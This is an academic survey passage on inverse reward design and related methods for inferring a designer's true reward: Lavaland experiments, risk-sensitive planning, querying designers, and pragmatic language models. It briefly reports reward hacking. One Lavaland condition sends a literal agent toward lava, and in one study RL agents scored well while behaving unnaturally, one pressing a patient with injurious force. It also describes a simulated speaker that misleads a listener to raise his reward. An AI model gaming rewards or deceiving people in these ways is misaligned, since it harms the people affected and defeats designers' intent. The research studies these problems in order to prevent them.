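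The shift subtracts w · (1, 0, 1) from the reward of both routes. This amount differs between candidates, so the shift can change which candidate is worst for each route. An option whose features are all zero will win unless every candidate prefers the other option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that rewards are relative and need a reference point. In their appendix, they try three reference points, each of which subtracts an amount cᵢ from the reward under candidate wᵢ.

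One possible reference is the initial state. If staying put always scores zero, an agent that is very unsure about everything else will try to stay where it is. With the original features, standing still is (0, 0, 0), so Rob's scores are still −10 and 0.5. The engineer's recalibration no longer matters, because it shifts the reference and the routes by the same amount.

The second is the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, so the agent falls back on what it would have done there. For Rob these are (1, 0, 0), the dirt path. Compared with that path, the short cut adds one unit of lava, with a worst case of −10, and the detour replaces half a unit of dirt with grass, with a worst case of −0.5, so he takes the detour.

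The third compares each trajectory with all the others available, by setting cᵢ to the logarithm of Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. The score is then the log-probability that someone with those weights would choose the trajectory under the softmax rule. If the short cut and the detour are Rob's only routes, the short cut's worst case is that lava is bad, and the detour's is that lava is good. Both score about −10.5 in their worst case, so this method gives Rob no reason to prefer either.

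The training features worked best in the internal comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, which meant Rob could usually still find a route much like the ones he knew. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Work on training language models from human feedback has since used the same technique. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) subtracts a reference vector from all features before penalising uncertainty. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), that vector is typically the average of the features on the model's fine-tuning data, which is close to the second remedy.

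### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid on which Rob moves in four directions over target, dirt, grass and lava squares. The true reward is for reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. They generated the maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring squares match. Apart from the target, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

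Two of the four conditions gave the agent convenient features. In the side-effects condition, it had one indicator for each terrain, including lava, which never appeared in training. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps the first identified lava as the target and the second identified it as grass. If the proxy relies on the first sensor, an agent that takes the proxy literally goes to the lava. An agent using inverse reward design treats a reward based on the second sensor as equally likely, so it heads for a square that both sensors identify as the target.

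In the other two conditions, the agent received 50 numbers from each square instead of the indicators. These were drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on the hidden terrain type. The simulated designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observations condition, the researchers used 1,000 examples of the three known terrains to fit a linear function that predicted these rewards from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each square as one of the three terrains and assigned each label its reward.

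Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of test runs in which the agent touched lava. They compared a literal agent with agents that used each of their two approximations to the posterior, the sampled proxies and the imaginary demonstrations. With convenient features, inverse reward design reliably kept the agent off the lava, while the literal agent often drove into it. The results were essentially the same with raw observations, even though the agent had no feature for lava. Rewards that implicitly penalised squares with lava's unusual readings fitted the proxy as well as rewards that did not, so the worst-case planner avoided those squares.

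All the agents did worse with the classifier. It has to give every lava square one of three wrong labels, so on a map with several lava squares it has a fair chance of labelling at least one "target", which then attracts the literal agent. Inverse reward design has difficulty with the inference. It has to find a linear reward on the 50 raw numbers that explains behaviour planned from the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers, and also work out how uncertain that reward is.

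These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence about real designers, since every designer was simulated. In the first two conditions the program picked the proxy uniformly at random, and in the other two the researchers fixed the rewards. They also chose their planning method by trying the alternatives on the side-effects and reward-hacking features. Caution could only improve the score, because lava was bad on every test map and the score was the share of runs that touched lava, whether or not Rob reached the target, so an agent that never moved would have scored perfectly.

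### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that unfamiliar things can also be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot, which avoids lava, would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the table, there is a one-in-three chance that Alice values lava at +10, in which case she gets about ten fewer units of reward when the robot takes the detour.

The planner also ignores how probable the worst case is. If the posterior gives some disastrous candidate a probability of 1%, a set of ten samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and the agent will then ignore it. A set of 500 samples will almost certainly include it, and it will then determine the decision whenever it is the worst candidate. So the agent's caution depends on how many samples the programmer draws, which has nothing to do with what Alice wants.

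Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, cite the 2017 paper's avoidance of possible lava as an example of overly conservative behaviour. Their method, BROIL, accepts any posterior over rewards, including one from inverse reward design, and maximises

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases).

The second average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With α = 0.9, it covers the worst tenth of the posterior. The user sets λ from 0 (full caution) to 1 (the ordinary average). Brown and colleagues want a self-driving car to treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, whereas a vacuum cleaner can risk driving over an unfamiliar floor pattern.

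In the table, the worst tenth of the short cut's outcomes averages −9.4, so Rob takes the detour unless λ is above 0.96. If he had good reason to think harmful terrain was rare, he might instead assign probabilities of 1%, 49.5% and 49.5% to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The short cut's strict worst case would still be −10, but its average would be 5.7 and its worst tenth would average −0.6. With λ at one half, Rob would then take the short cut.

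In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, an agent sees a single demonstration that keeps to white squares, and must then find a route from a part of the map where red squares offer a short cut. With λ = 1, it goes through the red. With λ = 0, it avoids red completely if it measures its reward relative to the demonstrator's. If it measures absolute reward, it crosses one red square, because white squares may also carry a penalty and the long way round has many of them. Both versions did better across the posterior than two older methods, one based on the worst case and the other indifferent to risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapted the approach to policy-gradient learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour in small steps instead of solving a linear program.

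Another way to choose a middle course comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the possible rewards but pays a price for departing from the posterior. If τ sets that price, an option with uncertain reward r is worth

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)].

The formula becomes the average as τ grows without limit and the worst case as τ approaches zero. For a normal distribution it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which explains the common practice of penalising variance. That penalty can be badly wrong for other distributions. The short cut has a variance of about 67, so its penalised score at τ = 1 would be −32.5, although no candidate gives it a score below −10. Half of that variance comes from the possibility that lava is highly rewarding. Hahami and colleagues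 also use their formula to explain an earlier finding that using the worst case can do worse than using the average when the reward models are few or make similar mistakes. The minimum ignores what the other models contribute.

An agent could also count a missed opportunity as a loss. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret, which chooses the behaviour whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret compares two behaviours under the same reward, so shifting all the features makes no difference and the reference-point problem disappears. But minimax regret doesn't protect Rob from the lava, because both routes have a largest regret of 10.5, the short cut if lava is bad and the detour if lava is good. If Rob may randomise, his best policy is to toss a coin, which halves the largest expected regret but sends him into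 the lava half the time. That is reasonable if missing the gold is as bad as burning, but probably not if Alice has only one robot.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the same criterion for training. A mouse that nearly always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If an adversary picks the mazes in which the mouse's regret is highest, it will pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, this prevents the failure, while maximising average reward may not. In their experiments, current regret-based methods helped but did not always succeed. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Citing the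 2017 paper, they note that designers may get the reward wrong in such cases, and they leave the problem to future work.

Another option is to restrict the set of rewards the agent guards against. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in the states that a trusted reference policy visits. In states that policy never visits, which for Rob would include all lava, the correlation sets no limit and the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad. To reduce this over-caution, Liu and colleagues also try a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. Across five test environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic, their methods had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference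 policy, with competitive true reward. The weighted-sum version did less well when the true reward used features that the proxy lacked, as in traffic, where the proxy measured vehicle speed and the true reward measured commuting time. The worst-case scores also leave out trajectories that enter states the reference policy never visited, so they give little information about how the methods would handle lava.

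Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply to the pot-of-gold objection that the agent should ask the designer follow-up questions, which they expect to be key to dealing with misspecified rewards. Being able to ask also changes the case against maximising expected reward, because uncertainty affects what such an agent does once it can learn more. If Rob acts now, his expected reward is 0.88. If he first asks Alice for her lava weight, he will take the detour if she answers −10 and the short cut otherwise, for an average of (0.5 + 0.88 + 10.88) / 3 = 4.09. Asking therefore raises his expected reward by 3.2 units, and he should do it whenever the question itself would reduce his reward by less than that.

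A strict worst-case planner has no such reason to ask. The worst answer Rob could get is that lava is bad, and he would then take the detour for 0.5, which he can already guarantee without asking. If asking reduces his reward at all, it lowers his worst case. So the remedy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend does not follow from the planning rule they used. To ask sensible questions, an agent needs a rule that gives weight to good outcomes as well as bad ones.

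Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the expected-reward version to language-model agents, which ask a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that agents using a similar rule satisfied 56 to 59% of simulated users' preferences in household tasks, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often had no advantage.

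But nobody can correct Rob once he is in the lava. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that never observe their rewards and whose mistakes may be permanent. Such an agent acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks a mentor what to do everywhere else. It needs only a measure of how unfamiliar a state is and a mentor who knows what to do there, so it would ask about the gold as readily as about the lava, without estimating what either is worth.

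## What more can be learned by asking the designer again?

A mentor who tells the agent what to do in unfamiliar states has to be available whenever the agent meets one. A designer can instead answer questions before the agent is deployed, and several methods collect more evidence from her at that stage. The extra evidence is useful because a single proxy reward shows only which behaviour the designer thinks best in the training environment, not how she would rank the alternatives.

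Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a program that buys flights for Alice. She wants cheap flights, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the program picks a 6-dollar flight that she doesn't want. She adds a weight of −5 for layovers, the program picks the nonstop 7-dollar flight she was hoping for, and she considers the job done. One set of flights that fits this story is:

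| Price | Layover | Overnight | Alice's true reward | Her proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars | yes | yes | −14 | −11 |
| 7 dollars | no | yes | −10 | −7 |
| 8 dollars | yes | no | −13 | −13 |

Alice has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and nothing here reminds her because the best flight happens to be overnight. On another day, the program will buy a cheap overnight flight when she would rather pay a little more to travel by day.

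Inverse reward design narrows down Alice's overnight penalty only a little. With the other two weights fixed, the 7-dollar flight is best for any penalty between 0 and 6, so we can infer from her proxy only that the penalty is probably below 6. If we knew she preferred the 8-dollar flight to the 6-dollar one, we could infer that the penalty is above 2. But she has no reason to write a proxy under which either of those flights is best.

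### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, and often find that a change which fixes the behaviour in one environment spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead, a method they call independent reward design. They assume that, given her true reward, she writes each proxy without regard to the others. The likelihoods then multiply:

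P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N),

where w̃ᵢ is the proxy she wrote for environment Mᵢ.

Suppose Rob may meet dirt, grass and gravel, and Alice's true weights for them are 2, 1 and 0 in some order, with all six orders equally likely. On one training map Rob can cross one unit of either dirt or grass, and on another he can cross one unit of either grass or gravel. Alice writes the proxy weights (2, 0, 1) for the first map, which send Rob over the dirt, and (0, 2, 1) for the second, which send him over the grass. Neither proxy would produce the right behaviour on the other map. But if Alice chose both from the six possible orders and β is 2, the probability Rob gives to her preferring dirt to grass and grass to gravel rises from 17% to 73%. He is also 96% sure that she prefers dirt to gravel, although neither map gave him a choice between those two.

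To test the method, Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps, none of which contained every terrain. Each person designed rewards both ways, separately for each map and jointly for all five. The researchers showed them the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it. They then used the hidden reward to measure regret on 100 new maps.

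Independent design took less time and led to lower regret, and participants rated it much easier (5.49 on average, against 2.35). The benefit might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the rewards people had written for all five maps at once. This lowered the regret, but independent design still did better.

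A second study, with 60 people, used a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The participants set four weights, for distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. The results were similar. Over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments that the participants hadn't seen.

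Ratner and colleagues ran three more experiments on grid maps to find out when the advantage of independent design disappears. It was largest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods performed about equally well with only two terrains per map, because the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, because the designer had to think about every weight on every map anyway. Independent design saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although it still led to lower regret and people still found it easier.

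The advantage also shrinks when very few reward functions produce the right path on a map. Designing a reward for even one such map is hard, and the improvement in regret was no longer statistically significant. But a proxy that works on such a map is strong evidence of what the designer wants, because few other rewards would have worked. Regret on new maps was lower for both methods.

These experiments test how well people can turn a known path into numbers. The researchers acknowledge a limitation, which is that outside the laboratory Alice would have to work out the right path herself. This limitation matters most for the mistakes that inverse reward design is meant to catch, because a participant who copies a correct path can't overlook anything the path already accounts for.

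### Choosing between imperfect rewards

Active inverse reward design, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, restricts Alice's choice to a small set of reward functions, and the agent asks her which is best. In the flight example, both options give layovers a weight of zero. The first penalises only the price, so the agent would buy the 6-dollar flight. The second also penalises flying overnight, so the agent would buy the 8-dollar flight. Neither would make it buy the 7-dollar flight she wants, so she has to compare two inferior ones. She picks the second. Since both flights have a layover, her choice shows that she would pay 2 dollars more to travel by day.

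The agent updates its beliefs with the same likelihood as before, but the normalising constant Z(w) now sums over only the options offered. The agent also no longer has to guess the options, because it supplied them.

To choose a question, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

expected information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what she wanted, because she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent thinks her overnight penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and β is 1. It can't predict at all whether she will prefer the 6-dollar or the 8-dollar flight, so the first term is one bit. If it knew her penalty, it could predict her answer with 88% confidence, which leaves 0.53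 bits of uncertainty. The question is worth the difference, 0.47 bits. If the agent asked about two flights that she likes equally, whatever her penalty, her answer would be just as unpredictable but the question would be worth nothing.

Mindermann and colleagues designed two kinds of question. A discrete query offers a handful of complete reward functions. Because there are so many possible sets, the program builds a set one reward function at a time, always adding the one that most increases the expected information gain. In their tests, this worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. The program draws the options from a pool of 100 reward functions for which it has already planned, so Alice doesn't have to wait.

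Complete reward functions can be hard to compare when they differ in many ways. A feature query therefore fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few of the others, perhaps with sliders that show her how the behaviour changes. The fixed weights affect what she learns about the free ones. For instance, with layovers set to zero, the overnight weight determines whether the 6-dollar or the 8-dollar flight wins, whereas with layovers at −5, the 7-dollar flight wins over a wide range of overnight weights. Optimising both the fixed values and the choice of free features worked best, but optimising only the choice of free features also worked well.

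The researchers tested both kinds of query with simulated designers, on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A single choice from the full set of proxies taught the agent more than a single small query. But after as few as five small queries, even random ones, regret in new environments was lower than with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing informative queries lowered it further.

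Some simulated designers also had a quadratic true reward, which includes products of pairs of features. Alice might, for example, mind a layover more at night than during the day. Every question was still about simple weighted sums, but the agent could learn the quadratic reward because the inference depends only on the behaviour each option produces. An agent that wrongly assumed the true reward was a weighted sum became confident in its conclusions but had high regret.

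The simulated designers answered exactly as the agent's model assumed, with the same β, and were as accurate with large sets of options as with small ones. Mindermann and colleagues call the assumption of equal accuracy unrealistic, and they left tests with real people to later work. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so Rob would have to ask about a map that has lava to learn about lava.

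### Choosing the environment

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) introduced assisted reward design, in which the agent proposes the environments. Alice first writes a proxy for a few environments, and the agent computes its posterior over her true reward. It then searches a set of other environments for the one where the agent would learn most about her true reward from her next proxy. She sees how the agent would behave there, revises the reward, and the process repeats. She can write one reward for all the environments so far or, as in independent design, a separate reward for the new one.

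Rob can learn most about lava by asking Alice about a map on which the rewards he considers plausible lead to different routes. The map with the short cut through lava works because Alice will tend to write a proxy that leads to the detour only if she dislikes lava. The method also tends to find failures without looking for them, because the current reward is more likely to be wrong where plausible rewards disagree about what to do.

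The search takes a lot of computation. In the experiments, the agent considered 500 possible rewards in each of 64 environments, which required solving 32,000 planning problems, and each proposal took about four minutes. To keep the calculation manageable, He and Dragan also assumed that the designer's next proxy would be her true reward.

They tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from the other cars. They compared the method with random proposals and with a ranking by difficulty, which picked the scenes where cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer wrote one reward for all the scenes or a separate one for each. Some of the most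 useful scenes looked easy, such as a fairly empty road where the reward made the car crash.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they personally preferred, in four rounds with each method. Without a known true reward they couldn't measure regret, so they counted how often the car broke seven rules, such as hitting something, leaving the road or accelerating too hard. Rewards designed with He and Dragan's method led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated it better than the difficulty ranking at finding scenes where the current reward failed. In some of these scenes the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke none of the seven rules, so a search for violations would have missed them.

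The agent can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. Alice no longer has to remember lava when she writes the reward, but whoever builds the map generator must include it. He and Dragan acknowledge that the agent may still fail in unanticipated ways if it later meets environments very different from those available during development. If the reward has no feature for lava, Alice must add one when she sees the problem. The agent then recomputes its beliefs from all her earlier proxies with the new weight included.

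### What the methods ask of a person

| | Independent design | Active design | Assisted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Writes a reward for each environment | Picks a reward from a short list, or sets a few weights | Revises a reward when she sees it in a new environment |
| Who chooses the environments | The designer | The designer | The agent |
| What she must judge | The best behaviour | Which of several inferior behaviours is better | The best behaviour in scenes she may not have considered |
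| Tests with people in the original paper | 90 in the two main studies | None | 14 robotics experts |

Active design requires the least work per question, but Alice may find it harder to compare two bad flights than to recognise a good one. With assisted design, she still has to write rewards, but the agent searches for cases she has overlooked. All three methods use the same likelihood, so an agent could combine them. It could, for example, propose a map with lava and then offer Alice two rewards that treat the lava differently.

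### Comparing behaviour instead of writing rewards

Much recent work asks people which of two trajectories they prefer instead of asking them to write a reward. The robot can still choose the environment in which it asks. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot draws several different rewards from its posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats this in many imagined environments, for instance by changing a road surface from grass to gravel, and asks about the most informative pair it found in any of them.

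Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. The tasks were carrying a cup across a table without passing over electronics and planning a delivery route that avoids asphalt. The median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the route. A method that showed people random trajectories in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. Like Ratner and colleagues, they told the participants what to want.

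People can also neglect a feature they can see. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a demonstrator who keeps a robot's coffee cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. Ordinary inference treats the demonstrations as equally informative about both distances, so it may produce a wrong estimate, with high confidence, of how much the distance to the person matters. Their robot uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to detect the neglected feature, discards what it had inferred about that feature's weight and focuses its questions on that feature. It also tells the demonstrator which feature to concentrate on.

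In simulation, discarding the misleading inference improved the reward score by an average of 13% over standard questioning after five questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected beliefs and the explanation each helped, and they helped more together. That study didn't test the detection step, because the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. With explanations, performance in simulations with one neglected feature peaked early and then declined, because a person who thinks only about distance from people never shows how much that distance matters compared with everything else. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns.

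Both methods start with a list of features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives non-experts a way to produce one. The designer lists her objectives and asks why each matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". She then finds a measure for each answer, such as the trip's duration. An algorithm removes redundant measures, and the designer compares hypothetical outcomes to set the weights. Each comparison cuts through the middle of the remaining region of possible weights, so the region shrinks quickly.

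Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict. But as with any model that assumes people choose perfectly, one wrong answer can rule out the true weights, and here no later answer would reveal the error because none can conflict with it. Their paper presents the process and its theory but no user study.

### Tools for writing and checking rewards

People still write rewards by hand, and software can help them check the result. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a score that compares how a reward ranks pairs of trajectories with how an expert ranks them. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All of them could see each trajectory's total reward, and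 six also saw the score.

Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it, so Muslimani and colleagues developed a way to learn the reward directly from the expert's preferences. Even a perfect score gives no information about features, such as lava, that appear in none of the trajectories.

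Language models can now write reward functions, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that asking for one often gives poor results, even with a very detailed description of the goal. In their method, two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator and agree on a short list of features. The method then generates pairs of outcomes and learns the features' weights from preferences between them.

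In one test on an insulin treatment simulator, a language model supplied the preferences from a realistic written description of the goal. The resulting reward scored 0.85 on the same alignment coefficient, while rewards that a model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. The method also did better in most of the other tests, but worse in one traffic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested it with human labellers, who may struggle to compare outcomes that could never happen.

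Other systems have a language model write a reward as code, train an agent on it, look at the results and revise the code. The benchmark study *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these systems and notes that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But agents that scored well often behaved strangely. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

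This was a small check, with only two of the researchers as raters, but through it the researchers found a problem with automatic checking. A model was judging video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves.

An agent could in principle treat a reward written by a language model as evidence of what the user wants, just as Rob does with Alice's proxy. But the likelihood would have to change, because it describes a designer who picks proxies by how well they serve her own wishes. These systems pick rewards by a benchmark score or a model's judgement of the behaviour, so the chosen reward is evidence of what the user wants only to the extent that a high score reflects it.

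## How can an utterance be read as a choice of reward?

The methods described so far ask people to write reward functions, choose between them or compare behaviour. Most people would find it easier to say what they want. An agent can treat their words as evidence too, by inferring why a speaker said one thing when she could have said another. Philosophers and linguists studied this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to reward functions.

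If Alice says "some of the apples are red", most listeners conclude that not all of them are, though her words do not literally mean this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a similar example about athletes who smoke, in which the speaker can add "indeed, all do" to cancel the suggestion without contradicting herself.

The philosopher Paul Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond what she says. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) starts from the idea that conversation is cooperative, so listeners expect a speaker to follow certain maxims. These include being as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires and not saying what she believes to be false. If Alice knew that all the apples were red, saying "some" would be true but not informative enough. A listener who assumes she is cooperating therefore infers that "all" would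 have been false.

### Literal listener, speaker, pragmatic listener

Grice's maxims are qualitative. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model replaces them with the single assumption that speakers choose their words approximately rationally, and applies Bayes' rule. Goodman and Frank (2016) set out the model in three steps in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*.

The literal listener takes an utterance u at its conventional meaning. He rules out every state of the world in which u is false and keeps his prior probabilities, rescaled, for the rest. The speaker knows the true state w and wants this listener to believe in it, so she picks her words by the softmax rule:

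P_speaker(u | w) ∝ exp(β log P_literal(w | u)).

The pragmatic listener hears u and works backwards to the state that would have led such a speaker to choose it:

P_pragmatic(w | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | w) × P(w).

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, apply this to "some", with three objects and the alternatives "none", "some" and "all". If Alice says "some of the apples are red", the literal listener gives one, two and three red apples a probability of one third each. Had she said "all", he would have been certain of three. With β = 1, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give to the truth. If all three apples are red, she therefore says "some" with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or one quarter. If one or two are red, "some" is the only true thing she can say. Starting from equal prior probabilities, the pragmatic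 listener arrives at the last column:

| Red apples | Literal listener, after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 33% | 100% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 11% |

With β = 2, the last figure falls to 5%. So in this model, how strongly the listener infers "not all" depends on how carefully they think Alice chooses her words.

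The implicature also depends on what Alice knows. Suppose she has looked at only one of the three apples, and says "some" if it is red and nothing otherwise. Even if all three were red, she wouldn't say "all", because she couldn't know that. The probability of three red apples is then 50%, and "some" no longer implies "not all". Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this prediction on 50 people with stories such as one about Laura, who receives three letters that almost always contain checks. She says how many letters she has looked at, and that some of them have checks inside. Participants divided 100 dollars between the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, the difference was not statistically significant. This analysis excludes answers from people who doubted that Laura knew only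 what she had looked at.

We can infer little from Laura's "some" about letters she hasn't opened, much as Rob could infer nothing about lava from Alice's proxy. In both cases the listener needs to know what the speaker had seen or considered.

A listener could also imagine a speaker who anticipates a pragmatic listener, and so on without end. Goodman and Frank report mixed evidence that people do this. In several experiments, participants performed at chance when a game required deeper reasoning, though a later study found signs of it in about 15% of participants. Goodman and Frank also distinguish whether listeners treat speakers as rational from whether speakers actually are. To explain how people understand one another, it is enough that listeners treat speakers as rational. An agent trying to learn someone's true reward also needs to know whether speakers are rational, because it will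 draw wrong conclusions if they choose their words differently than it assumes.

### The designer as a speaker

In the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the apples sentence to explain their method. They call the speaker in these models "directly analogous" to the reward designer, and they describe inverse reward design as a model of pragmatic reward interpretation. The parts correspond as follows.

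| Conversation | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| The state of the world, which the speaker knows | The true reward |
| The things she could have said | The available proxy rewards |
| The literal listener | An agent that maximises the proxy in the training environment |
| The speaker | The designer |
| The pragmatic listener | An agent that infers the true reward from the proxy |

The comparison also explains why only some omissions are informative. Saying "some" suggests "not all" because "all" was available and would have served Alice better if it had been true. A penalty for lava was also available, but it would not have helped her on a map without lava, so its omission doesn't suggest that she is indifferent to lava.

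People reason this way about objects as well as words. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays in a simulated room so that another player could work out which door each key opens. A model of the designer based only on how far the player would have to walk correlated with people's placements at 0.32. A second model, which also included what the player would infer from each placement, correlated at 0.95. The researchers picked the best-fitting parameters for both models, and the second has more of them, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap. The difference between the models was much smaller for the 50 people who had to interpret the rooms, 0.95 against 0.91. Ying and colleagues note that their problem reverses inverse reward design. Their designer knows what the player wants, and the player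 has to infer how the room works.

The speaker in the apples example wants her listener to have accurate beliefs, while the designer wants her agent to behave well and doesn't care what it believes. One row of the table obscures this difference. To read an utterance as a choice of reward, we need a speaker whose aim, like the designer's, is for her listener to behave well.

### From accurate beliefs to good decisions

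Grice stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, but he called that too narrow, since people also talk for purposes such as "influencing or directing the actions of others". Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, give the example of a friend who is about to step into a busy street. If all that matters is how much the friend learns, a remark about a passing cloud can be as good as a warning about a car.

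Their alternative is a speaker who works out how each possible utterance would change the listener's beliefs, and therefore his choice, and prefers utterances that lead to high reward. They simulated this speaker in a game with nine objects, each combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Every colour and shape adds a fixed amount to an object's value. The speaker knows these amounts and may send one message about one of them, such as "blue is −2". The listener then picks one of three objects.

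A speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs chose at random among the true messages, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. The reward-maximising speaker earned him 1.28, but she told the truth only 36% of the time, and her messages earned him slightly less than the honest speaker's when he faced other sets of objects (0.52 against 0.54). When she chose her message with all nine objects in view, she told the truth 53% of the time, and the listener earned 0.95 on average across all sets of three. So what such a speaker says, and how far a listener can apply it to other decisions, depends on how many decisions she has in mind.

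Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues made that number part of the model in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022). Their co-author Hadfield-Menell was also the lead author of the inverse reward design paper. The same five researchers present the model more briefly in a workshop paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), which explicitly describes the speaker as a reward designer. Other researchers have used this speaker for different purposes. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), for instance, the speaker answers "why?" questions, and a good answer is one that leads the listener to better actions.

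### The horizon

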